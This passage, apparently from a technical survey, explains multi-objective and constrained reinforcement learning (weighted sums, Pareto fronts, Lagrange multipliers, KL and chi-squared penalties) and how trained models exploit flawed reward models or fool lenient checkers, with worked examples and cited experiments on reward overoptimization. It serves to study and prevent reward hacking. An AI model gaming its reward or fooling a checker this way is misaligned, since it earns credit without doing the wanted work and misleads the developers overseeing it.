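The other is a network too small to represent every mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this in multi-task learning, where one network makes several kinds of prediction and training minimizes a weighted sum of their errors. The networks are linear, with a shared layer of q numbers that feeds k tasks. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest error at once and the front is a single point. If q is smaller, reducing one task's error can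 increase another's.

When q = 1, the network reduces each input to one number, and every task's prediction is a multiple of it. The number is useful to a task if it correlates strongly, whether positively or negatively, with that task's ideal predictions, because the task's own multiplier can reverse the sign. Because signs don't matter, the achievable results form several curved surfaces (four for three tasks). A result that treats the three tasks evenly can lie in a valley where surfaces meet and still be on the Pareto front. The sliding line is now a sliding plane, and it touches the higher ground around the valley before it reaches that result.

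For q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary under mild assumptions about the front. They estimate that the chance of randomly drawn tasks meeting it shrinks exponentially with the number of tasks.

They tested this on SARCOS, a data set for predicting the torques of robot arms from their positions, velocities and accelerations. They chose three arms for which the condition fails and trained 100,000 networks, each to minimize a randomly weighted sum of the three errors. The results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the networks did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two algorithms that combine the tasks' gradients without fixed weights found balanced results in the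 middle.

Randomizing between networks also makes the achievable set convex again. If a system uses one network with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, its expected errors are the weighted averages of the two networks' errors. A single small network may be unable to reproduce this mixture.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Hu and colleagues cover only linear networks of width 1 or k − 1, on tasks that share the same inputs. Language models are nonlinear and far larger. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove that weighted sums recover the entire front if the language model can represent every probability distribution over responses and training maximizes the weighted sum for every choice of weights. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy. That seems too generous, because no finite network can set the probability of every response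 to every prompt independently. But their experiments produced convex fronts, and a large model can probably come close to most mixtures of two behaviors it can already produce.

### The claim that weighted sums provably miss policies

Many recent papers present the limit as a general fact about reinforcement learning. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, call linear weighting "theoretically incapable" of finding policies in the non-convex regions. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limit as well established. These statements are correct if taken literally, but they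 don't establish that a given task's front has such regions, and it has none if the policies can randomize freely. A footnote in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states more carefully that linear weighting can recover the full front when the front is convex.

The 2025 language-model paper argues that we should expect dents because random outputs make the rewards a highly non-convex function of the model's parameters. That function is indeed non-convex, but the set of achievable rewards can still be convex. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^−θ), and C has the remaining probability. T and E are then S-shaped functions of θ, neither convex nor concave, yet every value of θ gives a point on the straight segment from A to C. A dent appears only if there is a mixture the network can't produce.

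Curved functions of the parameters can also cause training to get stuck. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) accept that weighted sums lead to the Pareto front when a table stores the policy's probabilities for each state separately. But they argue that with neural networks, training on the sum tends to settle in a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the sum. In that case, a good policy does maximize the weighted sum, but training doesn't reach it.

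The experiments in these papers mostly concern training. The 2025 paper trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared three fixed sets of weights with a method that increases the reward whenever a checkpoint extends the front. With GRPO and the weights that favored accuracy, that method averaged 85.0% accuracy with 619 tokens per response, against 83.2% and 701 tokens for fixed weights. With equal weights, it was slightly less accurate than fixed weights, at 82.5% against 83.2%. The paper also found that some rewards level off early while others are still improving, which is a good reason to change weights during training. But it tested only three sets of fixed weights, so it can't rule out that another set would have worked.

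Other comparisons found little or no disadvantage to fixed weights. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) repeats the usual warning that a weighted sum can miss dented regions of the front. But on a task of reducing bias in predictions from census data, it found that a weighted sum produced a front qualitatively similar to that of a method without this limitation, though the weighted sum needed more settings to cover it. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the task losses, together with standard regularization, matched or beat complex multi-task optimizers. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tried nonlinear combinations that could in theory reach dented regions, but some of them made training too noisy to control.

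For a developer using a large language model, flat edges and incomplete training are therefore more likely to cause trouble than dents. A small change in weight that flips the model from careful work to guessing is not by itself evidence of a dent, because a flat edge produces the same jump.

### Being on the front is not enough

All this work treats the Pareto front as the goal, which makes sense when people want both rewards for their own sake. For example, a summary should be both well written and faithful, so a policy that could improve on one without losing the other is worse than it needs to be.

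An exploitable reward is different because a policy can score high on it without behaving any better. Suppose E comes from a reward model that overrates a certain phrase, and C earns its full point of E by repeating that phrase. C is still on the Pareto front, since no other policy earns as much E. Another policy, D, earns 0.9 of T and 0.05 of E. D is off the front because a mixture that follows A seven times out of eight and C otherwise earns the same T and 0.125 of E. Yet anyone who cares about the wanted behavior would choose D over C. The extra E that puts the mixture ahead of D comes entirely from the repeated phrase.

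Measures of progress based on the front have the same weakness. A common one is the hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed corner. Measured from (0, 0), the policies A, B and C cover an area of 0.375. If training produces a stronger exploit that moves C to (0.2, 2), the area grows to 0.575, although no wanted behavior has improved. The adjusted method in the 2025 paper multiplies the reward by a factor that rises with each gain in hypervolume. If one of the rewards is exploitable, this method would reinforce a model more strongly when the model found a better exploit.

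## Constraints and Lagrange multipliers in place of fixed weights

The weighted sum doesn't show which weight w will produce at least 80% correct answers, so a developer who wants that result usually trains, measures T, changes w and trains again. A weight that works can still fail later if the model finds a better exploit. The alternative is to specify the 80% minimum directly and let an algorithm adjust the weight during training.

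### The constrained problem

The developer picks a floor c and looks for the policy that solves

maximize E(π) subject to T(π) ≥ c.

A reinforcement learning task with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it with costs instead of a trusted reward, and requires a policy's expected total cost to stay below a limit. The two definitions are equivalent if T is the cost with its sign reversed. A policy that meets every limit is called feasible.

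To solve the problem, most methods combine the two rewards into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E(π) + λ[T(π) − c].

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. A policy below the floor loses λ for every point by which its T falls short.

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum again. The term λc is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest Lagrangian is the one with the highest E + λT. Dividing by 1 + λ turns that into the familiar form with

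w = λ/(1 + λ).

A multiplier of λ = 1 corresponds to w = 0.5, and λ = 9 to w = 0.9. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that choosing a fixed multiplier by hand is no easier than designing a single reward that covers everything. The constrained approach differs from a weighted sum only because λ changes during training.

### Updating the multiplier

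After each round of training, the algorithm measures T and sets

λ_new = max(0, λ + η[c − T(π)]),

where η is a step size. If T is below the floor, the multiplier goes up. If T is above it, the multiplier goes down, but not below zero.

We can try this on two of the policies from the earlier example. Policy A works out every problem (T = 1, E = 0) and policy C guesses in one word (T = 0.2, E = 1). We leave out policy B, the short sketch, because it never has the highest score. A scores λ and C scores 1 + 0.2λ, so A scores higher once λ passes 1.25. Let the floor be 0.8, the step size 0.5 and the starting multiplier 0. Suppose also that each round trains the model until it reaches the highest-scoring policy for the current λ.

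| Round | λ | Best policy | T | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | C | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | C | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | C | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | A | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | A | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | C | 0.2 | 1.5 |

From round 6 on, the run repeats three rounds of A and one round of C. Over each cycle T averages 0.8 and E averages 0.25. These are the returns of the mixture that follows A 75% of the time, which no fixed weight could single out. But in any given round the model follows either A or C, so a developer who stops after round 8 gets a model that always works problems out, while stopping one round later gives a model that always guesses.

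Training to completion in every round takes a lot of compute, so primal-dual methods alternate small updates to the policy with small updates to the multiplier. (Constrained versions of RLHF do the same with a learned safety score.) *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) updates the policy much faster than the multiplier, so that the policy has nearly adapted to each new multiplier value. The paper proves that training then converges to a feasible policy, as long as every local minimum of the cost is feasible. The proof requires step sizes that shrink toward zero, unlike the constant 0.5 in the table, and it doesn't guarantee that the final policy earns the most E.

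### Stronger exploits

Suppose training discovers a better way to exploit E, and C now earns 10 points instead of 1. A fixed weight of 0.6 kept the model on A before, but C now scores 4.12 against A's 0.6, so the model switches to C. With a multiplier, λ must now exceed 12.5 instead of 1.25 for the model to prefer A. While the model follows C, T is 0.6 below the floor and λ rises by 0.3 per round. After 42 rounds, λ reaches 12.6 and the model switches to A. T again averages 0.8 in the long run.

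The main advantage over a fixed weight is that training can't settle on a policy below the floor, however much an exploit earns, because λ keeps rising for as long as T is too low. But a stronger exploit takes longer to suppress. The original C lasted 5 rounds, and the stronger version lasted 42.

The multiplier also removes the need to know R, the range of E, in advance. Let ε be the room above the floor, meaning the highest achievable T minus c. Suppose the constrained solution π* also has the highest Lagrangian, which is true under conditions given below. Its Lagrangian is just E(π*), because either λ is zero or T equals c exactly. The policy with the highest T has a Lagrangian of E(π_T) + λε, which can't be larger, so

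λ ≤ [E(π*) − E(π_T)]/ε ≤ R/ε.

As a weight, this limit is R/(R + ε), the same worst-case weight the exchange bound gave. In the original example, R is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the worst case is λ = 5, or w = 0.83. The multiplier in the table never goes above 1.5, or w = 0.6, because it rises only as far as the available exploits require.

If no policy can reach the floor, the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely. For example, if the questions are so hard that training on T alone would reach only 60%, a floor of 80% pushes the weight on T toward 1, and E gradually stops affecting training. Implementations often cap the multiplier to keep training stable, as Tessler and colleagues do in their general algorithm. But a cap of 10 limits the weight on T to 0.91, so an exploit that gains more than 8 points of E while losing 0.8 points of T would still increase the combined reward.

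### Early experiments on simulated robots

Achiam and colleagues compared constraints with fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot maximized its reward but violated the zone limit massively. With a penalty of 5, it mostly stayed inside the zone but never learned to earn any reward.

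Their own algorithm recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the old value. It also limits how far each update can move the policy. They proved a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed the limit after one such update. The version they ran approximates this update, and it kept costs close to the limit in every task.

They also tested the ordinary multiplier method, which usually ended within the limit. But in Ant-Circle, the robot roughly complied only until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost spiked. The multiplier then took time to adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward.

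Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25% to make the motors last longer. They compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell below gives the torque, then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
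| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same penalty of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, but it stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward. The adaptive multiplier kept every robot below the limit or within two points of it. It did badly on the walker, which earned more than five times as much reward with no penalty and still met the limit.

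These experiments show that a penalty chosen for one robot can fail on another. But both papers tried only a few widely spaced values, so a careful search for each robot might have found a fixed penalty that worked as well as the multiplier.

### The monitoring problem

The switching between A and C is not just a result of the large step size. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small problem where the multiplier method keeps switching between policies that all break the constraints.

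An agent moves among three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀, it must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂, it can either stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible in R₀. Time in R₀ takes the place of E, and time in R₁ and time in R₂ are the two trusted rewards, each with its own floor and multiplier.

The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each region a third of the time. No feasible policy can spend more than a third of its time in R₀, because the other two regions take up at least two thirds.

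When the multipliers are fixed at λ₁ and λ₂, then apart from a constant, each step earns 1 in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. The best policy depends on how these three amounts compare.

- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ every second step. R₁ and R₂ share the other half of the time, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less.
- If either multiplier is above 1, the agent goes to the region with the highest multiplier and stays there.
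- If one multiplier is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent never visits the region with the lower one.
- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same and all policies tie. Tossing a coin is among the best policies, but so is staying in R₁ forever.

No choice of weights singles out the right policy, and the only choice that allows it allows everything else too.

The multiplier method still produces the right behavior over time. If the agent has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until it passes 1 and the agent moves there. Then λ₁ falls and the agent leaves. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers and always follows a best policy for their current values meets every floor in the long run with probability one. The gap between its average reward and the best possible is at most proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some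 policy exceeds every floor and that the measurements used in the updates are correct on average.

The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of actions, not to the policy at any one moment. In their simulation, the policy at R₁ alternated between always leaving and always staying, and the agent spent an average of one third of its time there. Unless it hits zero, each multiplier is proportional to the total time by which its region has fallen behind, so it serves as a memory of past behavior. If the multipliers stop updating, the agent follows one non-compliant policy from then on.

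Developers normally stop the updates when they finish training and deploy the last version of a model. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested a primal-dual method over 400,000 short runs and found the same switching, with an extra delay. In one case λ₁ passed 1 at about run 382,000, but the policy had to relearn what to do and didn't change until about run 390,000, so the violations lasted longer.

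The remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. Training is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the policy also receives randomly chosen multiplier values as input and learns the best behavior for each. During use, the multipliers keep updating according to what the agent does, and the policy responds without relearning. On a larger version with four regions and floors of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs met every floor.

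The same remedy would be awkward for a question-answering model. Someone would have to keep measuring T after deployment, when the correct answers are usually unknown. The model would also still alternate between working and guessing, so some users would get only guesses for a while.

### Zero duality gap

The monitoring problem seems to contradict an earlier theorem by the same four researchers. Let P* be the most E that a feasible policy can earn, and for each λ, let d(λ) be the highest Lagrangian that any policy achieves. The best feasible policy has T at or above c, so its Lagrangian is at least P*, and so is d(λ). The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes d(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and P*.

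Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every floor (Slater's condition). The proof uses the convexity of visit frequencies described earlier. Averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for two different floors gives the visit frequencies of another policy, which meets the average of the two floors and earns the average of the two amounts of E. The best achievable E is therefore a concave function of the floor, and a standard theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

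In the example with A and C,

d(λ) = max(0.2λ, 1 − 0.6λ).

Its minimum is 0.25, at λ = 1.25. The feasible mixture of 75% A and 25% C also earns 0.25 of E, so the gap is zero. If the model could follow only A, B or C without mixing them, A would be the only feasible policy, so P* would be 0 and the gap would be 0.25.

The theorem is about values, but a developer needs a policy, and knowing the right multiplier doesn't identify one. At λ = 1.25, A, C and every mixture of them have a Lagrangian of 0.25. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the solutions of the constrained problem are always among the policies with the highest Lagrangian at the best λ, but policies that violate the constraint can be among them too. Such ties are common because the constrained problem often has only randomized solutions, while for any fixed multiplier at least one policy with the highest Lagrangian is deterministic.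 At the best λ, that deterministic policy must have the same Lagrangian as the randomized solutions.

Floors and fixed weights therefore trace the same Pareto front, as Paternain and colleagues write, but only a floor can select a particular point on a flat edge of that front.

They extend the theorem to neural networks by showing that the gap grows at most in proportion to how badly the network approximates an arbitrary policy. They add that many networks used in control output only an average action and perhaps a variance, so they cannot approximate every policy well.

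### A single policy that complies

One way to get a compliant policy is to save every version of the model during training and pick one at random for each use. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply only to this kind of mixture. Storing every version takes a lot of memory, and any single version may violate the constraints badly.

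They instead break the ties with a bonus for randomness, the remedy described earlier for flat edges. In the monitoring problem with both multipliers at 1, all policies earn the same reward, so the bonus selects the most random one, the fair coin toss, which is the correct solution.

The bonus also stops the switching between A and C. With a bonus of strength 0.1 and everything else as in the table, T reaches 0.79 by the eighth round and then approaches 0.8. The multiplier settles at about 1.39, and the model works out 75% of the problems. With a bonus of 0.01, the same step size is too large, and the multiplier keeps overshooting.

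Lu, Lin and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within any chosen error of the best feasible one, and that the number of policy updates needed grows roughly as the error to the power −3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. The proof covers policies stored as tables and some simple parametric ones, but not large neural networks.

### Averages and individual cases

A policy can fully satisfy the constraint and still guess on hard questions, because the constraint applies only on average, so good results on easy questions can offset the guesses.

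Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured this effect on a simulated car that drives to a series of goals with a safety budget of 25 per episode. One version of their agent had to keep its average cost within the budget. Its cost averaged 24.4 overall, but it exceeded the budget in 36.4% of episodes, with an average cost of 46.0 in those episodes.

Another version had a limit on the average excess above the budget, which low-cost episodes can't offset. This agent exceeded the budget in only 9.4% of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of 31.4. Its return was only slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0 for the first version. Both agents received a running total of their costs as an input, so they could act more cautiously as the budget ran out.

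This helps when T accumulates over a run or varies in degree, but not when T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In that case, every wrong answer falls short of a floor of 0.8 by the same amount, so limiting the average shortfall only limits the error rate again. To stop a model from neglecting hard questions, a developer would need a separate floor for them, with its own multiplier.

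The extreme version of this sets a floor for every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on total cost doesn't make each state safe, and that a single multiplier applies the same penalty everywhere. Setting a separate limit for each state in a continuous range would in theory require infinitely many multipliers.

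### Violations during training

The delay that Achiam and colleagues saw in Ant-Circle is still a problem for multiplier methods. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, reduce it by strengthening the multiplier temporarily whenever the policy is over its cost limit. If g is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, the policy update uses

λ + αg/‖∇g‖²

in place of λ. The factor α is between 0 and 1, and ‖∇g‖ measures how sharply the cost changes when the network's parameters change. Where the cost barely responds to small changes, the correction is larger. Where it responds sharply, the correction is smaller, so that the update doesn't overshoot. The extra term disappears once the policy is back within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem.

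CSPO returned to compliance faster than a standard multiplier method on all nine simulated driving and walking tasks, which shortens violations but doesn't prevent them. Recovery took an average of 5.2 training epochs instead of 14.0 on a newer ant task, and 2.3 instead of 20.7 on a hopping robot. CSPO had fewer violations on seven of the nine tasks, about the same number on the ant task (123 against 122), and more on one driving task (104 against 83).

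Constraint violations during training matter most for a physical robot, which can break something while it learns. For a language model that nobody uses until training ends, they matter mainly if training stops while the model is violating the constraint. A developer can guard against that by measuring T on fresh prompts before choosing which version to release.

### Measurement errors and the room above the floor

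The update uses the measured value of T, so the floor applies to that measurement. Random measurement errors are fairly harmless because they mostly cancel over many updates. If the true accuracy is 80%, for example, the accuracy measured on a batch of 100 answers will typically be off by about four points in either direction.

Systematic errors don't cancel. With the lenient checker in the earlier example from Moya and colleagues, a floor of 80% would count as met at a true accuracy of 48%. The multiplier may make this worse, because the weight on measured T rises when it is below the floor, and fooling the checker may be an easier way to raise measured T than solving the problems.

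One precaution is to build in a margin. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the measured cost, so their algorithm constrained an overestimate of the cost. This almost fully corrected for the algorithm's approximation errors. A margin doesn't help if the model can fool the checker at will.

A floor also allows the model to give up any T above it. A earns T = 1, but each round of A lowers the multiplier until C wins again, and average T falls to 0.8. The robots in Achiam and colleagues' experiments likewise used nearly all of the cost they were allowed. This tradeoff is fine if E measures something useful, such as brevity. If C earns its E through an exploit, the developer loses 20 points of accuracy for no benefit.

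Raising the floor reduces guessing. At c = 0.95, the best mixture guesses on 6.25% of problems instead of 25%. But the floor can't equal the highest achievable T, because no policy could then exceed it and Slater's condition would fail. Every mistake would raise the multiplier and nothing would lower it, so E would gradually lose its influence.

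## A penalty for leaving the reference model as the trusted term

In the examples so far, T has measured something about the task, such as correctness. In RLHF, a learned reward model often provides the only score, so there is no such T. Developers instead penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the kind of text the reward model learned to score.

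### The penalty as part of a weighted sum

The usual training objective is

E(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E(π) is the average score from the reward model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model works problems out half the time and guesses the other half. A policy that guesses 90% of the time then has a KL of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

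If we let T be −KL and divide the objective by 1 + β, we get the weighted sum with w = β/(1 + β). The reference model has the highest possible T, 0. The best policy's KL is at most its gain in E divided by β, by the exchange bound. If E has no upper limit, the policy's KL has no upper limit either.

The best policy has a closed form, the one Jiang and colleagues used for a sum of two rewards:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(E(y)/β) / Z,

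where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the best, take logarithms and solve for E(y), which gives β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. Any other policy falls short of the best score by β times its KL from π*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same identity for tasks with several steps, adding up the KL over the whole run.

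The formula also shows how much protection the penalty gives. Each extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies them by about 22,000. A response that the reference model gives once in a billion samples needs a lead of only 0.1 × ln(10⁹), or 2.07 points, to become as likely as all the others combined.

### Rare responses with huge rewards

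Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives that one-in-a-billion response 10,000 points, while all other responses earn about 0. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL of

0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.013 nats.

The average reward rises by about 10, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.0013. Every other response becomes 0.1% less likely, so behavior elsewhere hardly changes. But if the model writes a million responses a day, the exploit now appears about 1,000 times a day instead of once in nearly three years. Under the best policy for this objective, the model would give the exploit response almost every time, because the divergence would still be only 20.7 nats, a penalty of 2.07 points.

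If rewards can't exceed 1, raising the response's probability to one in a thousand gains at most 0.001. That is less than the penalty at β = 0.1, so the change no longer raises the objective. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.00013, and the change can raise the objective again.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when exploits with such a small penalty exist. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that this chance multiplied by e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed,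 while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

The proof takes all responses with a reward above some threshold t and scales up their probabilities until they add up to c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for c = 10, first when the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and then when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

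| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain for almost no penalty by using a rarer and more extreme exploit. This doesn't help with the light tail, because extreme rewards are too rare.

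Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy reaches any chosen average reward with a KL below any chosen positive limit. This applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value V is light-tailed, then V under such policies approaches a level no higher than the reference model's. The result doesn't require X and V to be independent.

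For a light-tailed reward, a limit on KL does limit the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. In the best case, V and X are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit, so lowering β raises the average true value without limit. The term e^((V+X)/β) splits into one factor for V and one for X, so when the two are independent, the policy favors high V just as strongly as it would if the reward model made no errors.

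Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that true value keeps improving unless the error is also independent of true value. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it is large for ordinary responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The responses with the highest rewards are then mostly ordinary ones whose errors happened to raise their reward, so selecting only those responses stops improving true value.

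The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL would more likely grow together, perhaps along with true value. They are more worried about systems that keep adjusting β, much like a Lagrange multiplier, to hold the KL near a target. Once the KL is fixed, a policy may gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

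### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous.

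Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 of reward, which is a very poor tradeoff, unlike the one in the worked example. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed too.

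Light tails haven't prevented reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured it with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of responses ranked by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

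For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

d(a − b log d), where d = √KL,

with a and b depending on the proxy model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference data, so the decline doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

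Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than generating many responses and keeping the best one, so the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of optimization.

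Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because errors and true value were not independent. Responses that a reward model scores too highly may have features that people dislike, such as excessive length. If so, lighter tails would not be enough, and the penalty would have to keep the policy away from those responses altogether.

### Stronger penalties

The KL penalty on rare exploits is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes an alternative, which is to cap the ratio itself. With a cap of 100, the one-in-a-billion response can't become more common than one in ten million, so its 10,000 points add at most 0.001 to the average.

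Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a χ² (chi-squared) penalty. The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 over the policy's responses. In the worked example, the policy gives the exploit once in a thousand responses, and the ratio for the exploit is a million, so the χ² divergence is about 1,000, compared with a KL of 0.013.

Their objective is

E(π) − σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ²,

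where σ is the standard deviation of E under the reference model, and ρ is the correlation there between E and the true reward. Suppose ordinary responses have scores with a standard deviation of 1. The exploit raises σ to about 1.05. If ρ is 0.5, the penalty for moving the exploit to one in a thousand is about 29 points, which outweighs the gain of 10.

This form comes from a theorem. If the gain in E, measured in units of σ, is greater than √((1 − ρ²)χ²), the policy must also earn more true reward than the reference model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will meet this condition. It also requires a finite σ, which the heaviest-tailed rewards don't have, and developers can only estimate ρ.

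For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation and take each action there. Ordinary KL penalties compare only the probabilities of actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the reference policy by the ordinary measure, but it pushed patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

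They tested the penalties on five tasks and measured the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
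| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

On glucose control, the KL penalty prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the reference policy, while the new penalty improved on it greatly. For the chatbot, using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which developers normally can't see.

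Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work by preparing for the worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with E under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever is worst for it. If E is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the objective becomes

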